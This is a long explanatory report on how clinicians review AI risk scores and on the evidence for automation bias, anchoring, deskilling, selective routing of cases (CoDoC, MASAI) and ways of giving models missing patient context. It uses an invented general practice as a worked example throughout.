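University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out that the explanations of the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This gave clinicians good reason to distrust the predictions, but they mostly trusted them anyway. The explanations recovered about 2 points of the lost accuracy, which could be chance. But the confidence interval runs up to 7.2 points, so the trial can't rule out that explanations undo more than half of the loss.

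Later experiments used language models, which give their advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group's diagnostic reasoning scored 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups scored the same on the three cases with sound recommendations, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

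Reviewers can miss errors because wrong suggestions mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These gaps include both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm.

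In all three experiments, clinicians made a diagnosis from case materials that contained evidence against the wrong answer. A nurse reviewing a risk score often lacks that evidence, and a 28% chance isn't wrong in the way that a missed pneumonia diagnosis is. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied a task closer to the nurse's in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. They gave 450 nursing students and 12 nurses predictions of which remotely monitored patients were heading for an emergency. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, and inaccurate ones made it much worse, according to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*. Nearly all the participants were students, who may be easier to mislead than experienced nurses.

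Clinicians can catch more errors when they can see the evidence. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest.

### How far a score pulls an estimate

A reviewer may also reject a score and still let it influence her. Psychologists call this anchoring, and one way to measure it is the *weight of advice*:

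(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which general practitioners estimated patients' cancer risk with help from an AI, a task very similar to reviewing a risk score. On average, they gave the AI's advice a weight of about 0.54, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

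Suppose the nurse estimates Mr Doyle's risk at 54% and then sees the model's score of 28%. If she gives the model's score a weight of 0.54, her revised estimate is 40%, and he still gets a call. But if her estimate for another patient is 40% and the model's score is 15%, her revised estimate is 26.5%, which is below the practice's threshold.

Moving towards advice is often sensible, and moving halfway is reasonable if the adviser is about as good as you are and has reached its view independently. It does harm when the nurse knows something that should have settled the matter. Someone who gives every prediction a moderate weight underweights the good ones and overweights the bad ones. This explains how clinicians can show automation bias here even though the radiologists reading the chest X-rays gave software too little weight.

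### Time pressure

Checking a score takes effort, and accepting it is the quickest way to finish. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when time is short. They had 28 pathology staff estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then do so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. In each round, participants had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

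The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a certain genetic test. They also measured reliance on the AI from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted).

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Correct answers changed to match a wrong AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
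| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Time pressure made people rely on the AI more, but it didn't increase the rate at which they gave up correct answers, which was about 7% either way. The wrong answers were further from the truth under time pressure, though 19 cases in each condition are too few for a firm conclusion. Participants would also have changed some answers after two weeks even without any AI, so part of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency.

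The AI brought participants' estimates closer to the truth on average. But when participants moved an estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, they corrected 29 wrong answers and made 38 right answers wrong. A clinic that judged a review step only by average error could miss this, even though the threshold is what matters for a care manager's list.

The task resembles risk-score review because participants give a percentage that matters mainly in relation to a threshold. But they had no clinical history, so they couldn't have known anything the AI didn't. They also worked against a ten-second countdown, whereas a nurse with 400 charts to review can set her own pace but still has to finish them. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

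### Rare errors

If 2% of a model's scores are wrong, a nurse who checks 50 charts perfectly will find one error on average. She could have accepted the other 49 scores without looking and been right. The more accurate the model, the less often she finds an error, and the more reasonable it feels to stop checking. Dratsch and colleagues relied on this effect when they made the system's first ten suggestions correct, so that radiologists would come to trust it before it made errors.

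Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice occasional errors in text that an AI drafted for them. In the study, 20 primary care physicians edited draft replies to 18 patient messages, and 4 of the drafts contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Between 13 and 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent without any edits (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). Three-quarters of the physicians nevertheless considered the drafts safe.

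Four errors in 18 is an error rate of 22%, which is not rare. Physicians who miss this many errors at that rate may well miss a larger share when the rate is 2%, but researchers would have to give similar reviewers the same errors at different rates to show that rarity itself causes the misses.

Reviewers do catch most errors in some settings where errors are common. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This fits the idea that frequent errors keep reviewers alert, though a garbled word is also easier to spot than a wrong risk score. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Nearly all the context that a risk model lacks is an omission of this kind. Thorough checking also takes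 time. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

### Loss of skill

A clinician who always has a computed answer gets less practice at reaching her own. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a resulting loss of skill at four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight polyps on the screen and used it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

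The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients on days when they didn't use it. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5) is large for three months.

Loss of skill may not explain the whole drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to see patients from their waiting lists, and they did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study lacked data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they search for polyps. In the second period, they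 found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the software on, which is lower than their unaided rate a few months earlier. This smaller drop could be chance, but it suggests that the patients or the pace of work had changed too.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline. Over three years, it compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with such software to 2,356 similar ones done without it. Even without the software, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept getting better, and the others neither improved nor got worse. The study covered a longer period than the Polish one but only one hospital, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, points out that developers of the software were on the research team.

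Neither study is very informative about reviewing risk scores, because both measured how well doctors spot polyps with the software off, and a reviewer nearly always has the score. A nurse might lose her sense of what a patient with a 30% risk looks like, but that sense may not have been very accurate, since formulas have often beaten clinicians at prediction. A greater concern is that she could become worse at noticing when a patient looks ill or sounds unlike himself. This could happen if reviewing scores keeps her at a desk, however good the software is.

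### What a high agreement rate can hide

OHSU's clinicians left 86% of scores unchanged, but very different kinds of review could produce that figure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scores are wrong, and any change to a wrong score corrects it. One reviewer might change 140 scores after reading every chart, while another might change 140 more or less at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
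| Scores left unchanged | 860 | 860 |
| Wrong scores corrected | 90 | 14 |
| Correct scores spoiled | 50 | 126 |
| Errors after review | 60 | 212 |

The gain in AUC at OHSU suggests that the clinicians' changes weren't random, but it doesn't show how they handled the scores they didn't change. They may have read those charts and agreed with the scores, or clicked through them and stopped only at patients they remembered.

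A clinic can test whether its reviewers catch errors by mixing past cases in with current ones. Some of the past cases would have charts that clearly contradict a low score, for example with a note that says "no longer taking insulin". Others should have correct scores, since a nurse who raised every score would catch every error in the test cases. After the nurse submits her decision on a past case, the software tells her it was a test.

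If the reviewer catches 24 of 40 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 45% and 75%, so a handful of planted errors would be too few to distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one. Putting all 40 into one batch of 400 charts would make errors much more common than usual, and she would probably be more alert. Spreading them over 2,000 charts keeps the planted rate at 2%. Even then, the test covers only facts in the chart, so it can't show whether she would have rung Mr Doyle.

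The alternative is to have another nurse rate 200 of the same patients without seeing the score or the first nurse's decision. If she puts 40 of them in a different group from the model and the first nurse changed only 6, the first nurse may be deferring to the score, or the second nurse may be a worse judge than the model. The only way to tell which is to check the patients' later hospital stays. In a study by Nover and colleagues (2025), summarised by epocrates, triage nurses predicted who would be admitted to hospital. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a model 85.4%, and combining the two did no better than the model alone. In a clinic with results like these, it would be sensible for a reviewer to seldom disagree with the model.

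Researchers could test deference more directly by showing all reviewers the same past patient, but giving half of them a risk score of 28% and the other half a score of 18%. If the two groups' final ratings differ by nearly ten percentage points, the reviewers are mostly following the score.

### Remedies and their cost

Training is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of time. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, wrong advice lowered physicians' scores even though each had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They might have done even worse without the training, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The other times given below are estimates for the invented practice unless a study is named.

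Judging a patient's risk before seeing the score doesn't stop a reviewer from following the score. The general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave their own estimates first, as measuring the weight of advice requires, and still moved more than halfway to the AI's figure. The more certain benefit is that the software can keep the first estimate. If the nurse writes 54%, sees 28% and settles on 40%, the practice can see that her first estimate and the model's differed by 26 points and have someone look at Mr Doyle again. Estimating first also gives her regular practice at judging risk unaided. At 20 seconds a patient, first estimates for 1,000 patients would add about five and a half hours to the 50 hours of review.

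Most explanations highlight the information a model used, and so far they have done little for clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding an explanation raised it only to 88.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A list of missing inputs, by contrast, gives the reviewer something to do. For example, a reviewer who reads "No information on whether he takes his medicines" can call the patient and ask. The list takes seconds to read, but the call takes ten minutes, so the practice has to decide how many calls its staff have time to make.

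A warning about the individual case may help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which was seriously wrong in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other language models. That group's reasoning scored 7.6 points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so either may account for the gain. A practice could copy the traffic light by running a second risk model and marking the patients on whom the two disagree. But if the insulin is missing from both models' data, both will be wrong about Mr Doyle and he won't be marked.

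Asking nurses to explain every decision invites empty answers like those to the Saudi drug alerts, and asking them to explain only changes encourages them to agree with the score. The practice could instead ask for a reason for every change and for a random tenth of agreements, chosen after the nurse has decided so that she can't tell which charts will need one. If she leaves 860 of 1,000 scores unchanged and each reason takes 20 seconds, explaining a tenth of those agreements takes about half an hour, compared with nearly five hours for all of them.

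If a practice limits a nurse to 20 charts an hour instead of 30, reviewing 1,000 charts takes about 17 more hours. On a ward, a cap could also lengthen the queue of alerts. The pathology experiment suggests that the main benefit would be smaller mistakes when the software is badly wrong. But more time doesn't guarantee more checking. In Qazi and colleagues' study, physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, about four times as long as a nurse capped at 20 charts an hour, and the wrong advice still misled them.

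## Can review be limited to the cases that need it?

When nurses review only selected cases, they have more time for each one, but the selection rule determines how many errors they have no chance to find.

### Three routing rules

The simplest rule is to review only the scores near the threshold, which in Mr Doyle's practice means the 80 patients who score between 25% and 35%.

Another rule is to send the least certain scores for review, meaning those that would change a lot if the developer had trained the model on slightly different records. The rule doesn't select scores for being near 50%, since the care manager will ring those patients anyway. The developer can measure how much scores change by training the model 200 times, each time on a different random sample of the old records. Mr Doyle's score might stay between 26% and 30%, while the score of a patient with a rare combination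 of illnesses might range from 15% to 45%.

A clinic can also send a nurse the cases in which it expects her to be more accurate than the model. To identify these, it needs past cases with a computed score, a nurse's estimate and a known outcome. If the nurse has been more accurate than the model for patients on insulin, for example, the clinic sends those cases to her.

Suppose some of the practice's 1,000 patients have stopped an important medicine without anyone recording it, and that this triples their odds of a hospital stay, as it does for Mr Doyle. Tripling the odds turns a risk of 12.5% into 30%. Anyone who scores less than 12.5% stays below the 30% threshold even after a correction, and anyone who scores 30% or more is already getting a call. Only the 150 patients in between can be in the wrong group for this reason.

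In this invented example, 15 of the 150 patients have stopped a medicine, including 10 of the 100 who score below 25% and 5 of the 50 who score 25% or more. Nine of the 15 have stopped insulin. Each review includes a ten-minute call, and the nurse always finds out if the patient has stopped a medicine.

| Who gets a review | Reviews | Reviews saved | Errors found | Errors left unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
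| Everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Scores from 25% to 35% | 80 | 920 | 5 | 10 |
| The 80 least certain scores | 80 | 920 | About 1 | About 14 |
| Patients on insulin who score 10% or more | 50 | 950 | 9 | 6 |
| Scores from 12.5% to 30% | 150 | 850 | 15 | 0 |

Choosing the least certain scores does no better here than choosing 80 patients at random, because stopping a medicine doesn't make a patient's score less certain. Choosing patients in the 25% to 35% band does better, and the band also includes 30 patients above the threshold, some of whom the nurse might rightly move below it.

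The insulin rule finds almost twice as many errors as the 25% to 35% band, with fewer calls. But the practice could adopt it only if the nurse had already reviewed enough insulin patients at all levels of risk. If she has seen only scores between 25% and 35%, nobody knows how well she would judge a patient who scores 15%. The practice would first have to send her all patients, or a random sample, for a while.

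Calling only patients who score between 12.5% and 30% finds all 15 errors in 25 hours, compared with 167 hours for calling the whole practice. A clinic can set its own band by working out how far a missing fact could move a score. Reviewers will still miss rarer, more serious facts in patients outside the band. For example, a fact that multiplied the odds by ten would matter for a patient who scores just over 4%.

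Useful context probably isn't confined to borderline scores, since Alur and colleagues found that emergency doctors' decisions added information at most score levels.

### Why a model can be confident and wrong

Suppose the practice has another patient, Mr Finch, whose record is identical to Mr Doyle's. He is 71, with the same diagnoses, prescriptions and past hospital stays, but unlike Mr Doyle, he injects his insulin every morning. The model gives both men 28%, with a range of 26% to 30%. Because their records are identical, any measure of uncertainty that software calculates from them must be the same too.

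More training data wouldn't help, because it would only narrow the range further around 28%, which is about right as an average for everyone with that record. The range reflects how precisely the developer has estimated that average, not how far one man's risk may be from it because of something nobody wrote down.

Some of the patients the practice knows least about may even get the narrowest ranges. A man who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses on file, so the model treats him like the many healthy men his age and might give him a 2% risk with very little uncertainty. A developer can make the score less certain when the software detects an empty field, such as a missing blood test, but the software can't detect that a bereavement is missing because there is no field for it.

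*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which AI models that answer medical questions rarely declined to answer where it mattered clinically. It also cites a study in which declining to answer did harm for under-represented conditions, even though the models' confidence looked accurate overall. These models differ a lot from a four-variable risk score, but a clinic using either would be unwise to assume that low confidence identifies the dangerous cases.

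### CoDoC

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) applies the third rule, sending a case to a person when a person is likely to do better. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it learns from past cases when to do this. Most of the team worked at Google or DeepMind. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023.

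CoDoC needs only three things for each past case: the AI's confidence that disease is present (from 0 to 1), the clinician's reading, and the true answer from a biopsy or other follow-up (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). It doesn't require the images or any changes to the AI.

CoDoC then calculates whether the AI or the clinicians did better at each confidence level. Suppose an AI gives 200 past mammograms a confidence of about 0.3 and classifies them all as clear. Radiologists recalled 10 of the women for more tests, and 3 of the 10 had cancer. Sending such mammograms to radiologists would find 3 cancers that the AI misses, but also cause 7 false alarms. If the clinic considers a missed cancer more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as bad as a false alarm, CoDoC should defer to radiologists at this confidence level.

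When the AI reports cancer with high confidence, radiologists can only cancel false alarms or wrongly dismiss real cancers, so the trade-off is the reverse of the one at low confidence. Usually, the AI decides the cases where its confidence in cancer is very low or very high, and clinicians decide those in the middle.

Counts like these are unreliable when there are few past cases, so CoDoC smooths them, using cases with similar confidence to improve the estimate at each level. On large datasets, smoothing gave nearly the same results as searching for the best cutoffs. It did better than the search on an American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

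Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two readers examine each mammogram and can ask for a third opinion. Historically, this process had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom a test correctly clears. When CoDoC selected which mammograms went to human readers, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity 96.9%, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

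Based on the two specificities, false positives fell by about a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer. This is less than the widely quoted 25%, but still a good result for a third of the work.

CoDoC also sent radiologists a larger share of the mammograms from women over 70, for whom the AI did worse, although nobody had given CoDoC their ages. The AI's confidence must have differed for these women. So confidence can sometimes reflect a fact the software lacks, if that fact leaves a trace in the data, but Mr Doyle's missed injections leave no trace.

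A second test used chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh and five commercial AI systems. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the systems but gave no improvement for the two most accurate. To find out whether a better rule might have worked, Dvijotham and colleagues let the method learn from the same cases they tested it on and send cases in up to ten separate confidence ranges to radiologists. Even with these advantages, almost no improvement was possible. A hospital could run this check on its own past cases before paying for a review step. A poor result would rule out routing by score, but not routing by something else, such as insulin use.

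All of this work used historical records, and no trial of CoDoC in live care seems to have followed. Other researchers have taken up the idea. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, which cites CoDoC, describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* (2026) reports an evaluation of Google's mammography software within NHS screening services, but there the software acted as one of the two readers.

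### How clinicians treat a deferred case

CoDoC's results depend on the assumption that clinicians behave the same way when they know that an AI has deferred to them. Historical records can't test this, because the radiologists in them were reading ordinary mammograms, not ones that a computer had picked out. If knowing does change their behavior, the real results will differ from the simulated ones.

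Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians. Each decided on treatment for nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which could be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. They treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

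For the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Hiding those predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message failed to give a needed treatment significantly more often than they had without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

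The participants may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although each had confirmed beforehand that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Since everyone did the unaided cases first, tiredness could also explain some of the difference. In practice the harm might be greater, because Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and a hospital can't do that.

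Mr Doyle's nurse might make a similar mistake if the software told her it had referred his case because the score was uncertain. The practice could store the reason for each referral but not show it to her until she has decided.

### One radiologist or two

The strongest evidence for routing by score comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In MASAI, software called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

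In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), a computer randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported or standard reading after a radiographer had taken the images. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in, but the radiologists did. In the AI group, the radiologists also saw the risk score and, for scores of 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas.

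The trial enrolled 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last round.

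| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With the AI-supported method, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women (95% CI 9% to 51%). For interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, the ratio between the groups was 0.88 (CI 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to consider the method no worse if the upper limit of the confidence interval was below 1.20, so it narrowly met their criterion. The trial doesn't show that the method reduces interval cancers.

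The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared later, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous after that, and others might never have. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, takes the more hopeful view, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

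MASAI can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks on the images. One radiologist with the marks may find more cancers than two radiologists without them. If so, a hospital that copied only the routing rule would get worse results.

A low score doesn't rule out cancer either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined Norwegian screening records with the version of Transpara used in MASAI. The software gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have had one reader instead of two. Some of those tumours may have been invisible at the time, so a second reader might not have helped.

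### What people cost in Singapore's eye screening

Singapore screens patients for retinal damage caused by diabetes by sending photographs of their eyes to trained graders. Xie, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*, modelled the cost of three ways of grading the photographs, based on 39,006 patients from 2015. In the semi-automated method, software checked all the photographs first and human graders assessed the ones it flagged. The review *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* gives the accuracy figures used in the model.

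| Grading | Cost per patient per year | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $77 | 89.9% | 99.2% |
| Fully automated | $66 | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Semi-automated | $62 | 89.9% | 99.6% |

Full automation cost more than a semi-automated method that kept some human grading. Out of 1,000 patients with healthy eyes, full automation would send 182 to a specialist, compared with 4 under the semi-automated method. Muoio reports in *AI-augmented diabetic retinopathy screening programs cheaper than human grading*, a trade press article, that a human grader needs about two minutes per case. An unnecessary specialist visit costs far more than two minutes of grading. The semi-automated method still cut the cost of human grading by 74%.

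The saving depends on wages and specialist fees in Singapore, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume the same sensitivity for all three methods, which means that graders never wrongly dismiss a patient whom the software has correctly flagged. If graders sometimes do, the semi-automated method would miss more disease than full automation.

*Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications for national screening programs* describes how Singapore later added a grading system called SELENA+ to its national programme. By the same calculation, a reviewer could save money for any risk score whose false alarms are expensive. Mrs Hale's practice would save much less by preventing a false alarm, because an unnecessary ten-minute call from a care manager costs little.

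### From images to risk scores

These image-screening results are good evidence that a computed score can be used to decide how much of a clinician's time a case gets, but much weaker evidence about context. A radiologist and the software use the same mammogram, and a second radiologist helps mainly by noticing something already in the image, whereas Mr Doyle's nurse helps by finding out something that isn't in his record. A rule that works for mammograms may therefore send her the wrong patients.

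MASAI also reduced the number of readers from two to one, so a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. In a practice that reviews only scores between 25% and 35%, nobody looks at the other 920 patients. Swedish hospitals saved time because they already used two readers, but any review would take extra time in a practice that has never reviewed its scores.

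Outcomes are also harder to interpret than in breast screening, where a biopsy can establish whether a woman has cancer. A care manager's call can prevent the event a score predicted, making a correct score look wrong. That makes it difficult to learn from past cases, as CoDoC does, whether the score or the clinician was right. A ward patient's condition may also change before a clinician reviews the score, whereas a mammogram stays the same until a radiologist reads it.

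### Auditing the patients nobody reviewed

A practice that reviews only some patients won't learn what it is missing unless it also checks a random sample of the others. If a share *m* of the unreviewed patients are in the wrong group, the chance that a sample of *n* patients contains none of them is (1 − *m*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the sample must be at least

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *m*),

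which is roughly 3/*m*. To detect a miss rate of 1%, an auditor therefore has to check 299 patients. If she finds no errors among them, the practice can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If she finds one, it knows that the rule misses people but has only a rough idea of how many.

This formula assumes a very long list of patients. In the example, the 25% to 35% band leaves 10 errors among 920 unreviewed patients, and a sample of about 240 is enough for a list that short. At ten minutes a call, the audit takes 40 hours, three times as long as the 80 reviews. A sample of 50 would take about eight hours but would more likely than not miss all 10 errors.

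Several practices that use the same model and rule could share the work, or one practice could spread the calls over a year. The audit would need repeating from time to time. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), a study of AI that suggests epilepsy drugs, similarly recommends that before using the software, a clinic should set the confidence level at which the software hands a case to a specialist, then check that level again as the clinic's mix of patients changes.

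The auditor also has to phone the patients, as the nurse does, because their charts may show no sign of any of the ten errors.

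## Can the missing context be given to the model instead?

A clinic needs reviewers because some facts about its patients never reach the model. The clinic could instead try to add those facts to the data before the software computes a score. Staff can ask a fixed question during routine care, software can infer nurses' worry from their charting, or a language model can read the free-text notes.

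### Asking a fixed question

Mr Doyle still collects his insulin, so the pharmacist who hands it over could ask whether he has missed any injections. If the model had a variable for the answer, his score could rise from 28% to 54% without a reviewer. But the developer can't estimate that variable's weight until the practice has recorded many patients' answers and seen which of them go into hospital. A fixed question would also miss any facts that nobody thought to ask about.

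On a hospital ward, nurses can supply some of the missing context. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and again if it changed. On an average day, 0.15% of patients went to intensive care. That figure rose to 2.6% in the 24 hours after a rating of 3 or 4, and to 5.8% after a rating of 4 alone. The AUC was between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on how the researchers grouped the ratings.

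Part of that accuracy may be circular, because nurses called a doctor or other clinician at least 93% of the time when a rating rose to 2 or more, and such a call can lead to a transfer. Independent reviewers confirmed 79% of the deteriorations suspected by nurses with more than a year's experience, compared with 68% of those suspected by newer nurses. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Nurses Worry* that "worry" may also mean different things to different people. In 611 cases, the bedside nurse and a senior nurse agreed 93% of the time on whether a patient was deteriorating. That agreement is less impressive given that nurses rated about 98% of patients as stable at the start of a shift.

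Families can also answer questions. InSight+ (2025), an Australian medical magazine, describes a health service where staff ask parents "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before each set of vital signs. HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* reports that 6.9% of the children whose parents were worried went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of those with no recorded worry. The hospital's own account, Monash Health's *Trust the parents*, reports that parents' concern was more strongly associated with intensive care than any abnormal vital sign was. But staff recorded an answer for only 24,239 of 73,845 emergency visits, so a model that used this question would lack that input for about two-thirds of visits.

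When staff ask about concerns also matters. In the British children's score described in *Assessing the performance of paediatric early warning scores*, nurses record their own concern every time but record the parents' concern only once the score reaches 3, so the score leaves out even strong parental worry about a child who scores 2.

Asking a fixed question takes little time. If it takes ten seconds and nurses ask it once a shift for each of 30 patients, a ward with three shifts a day spends 15 minutes a day on it.

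### CONCERN

Nurses often show that they are worried about a patient by taking extra vital signs, checking on him at hours when they would normally let him sleep, and adding comments to the chart. Colleagues rarely look at these entries, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which sets out the idea behind the CONCERN early warning system. One of the system's developers gives the example of a white blood cell count taken at 2 a.m., where the timing of the order is informative whatever the result (CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients*).

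The developers trained CONCERN on 217,166 hospital stays. Every hour, it uses the last 24 hours of a patient's record to estimate the risk of deterioration in the next 24. Deterioration means death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, a rapid response call or a transfer to intensive care. Everyone on the patient's team sees a green, yellow or red icon in their patient list and can click it for details. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone, and nobody has to confirm or dismiss it.

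*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at four hospitals in two health systems in the northeastern United States. The researchers randomly assigned 37 hospital units to display the icon and 37 to usual care, for a year at each health system. The table covers 33,024 hospital stays with CONCERN and 27,869 with usual care.

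| Outcome | CONCERN | Usual care | After adjustment, with CONCERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, as the first bad event | 181 | 265 | 36% lower risk (95% CI 22% to 47%) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 8.6% shorter (7.4% to 9.8%) |
| Sepsis, as the first bad event | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk (0.7% to 13.9%) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care, as the first bad event | 505 | 377 | 25% higher risk (9% to 43%) |

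Rossetti and colleagues report an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but their ratio of 0.914 and the average stays both imply 8.6%. They found no clear difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions.

A fall of more than a third in deaths would be a surprisingly large effect for a coloured icon, so the way the trial counted deaths matters. The trial excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, and it counted a death only if the patient had not already had sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. If the icon prompted a transfer and the patient then died in intensive care, the trial therefore recorded a transfer and no death.

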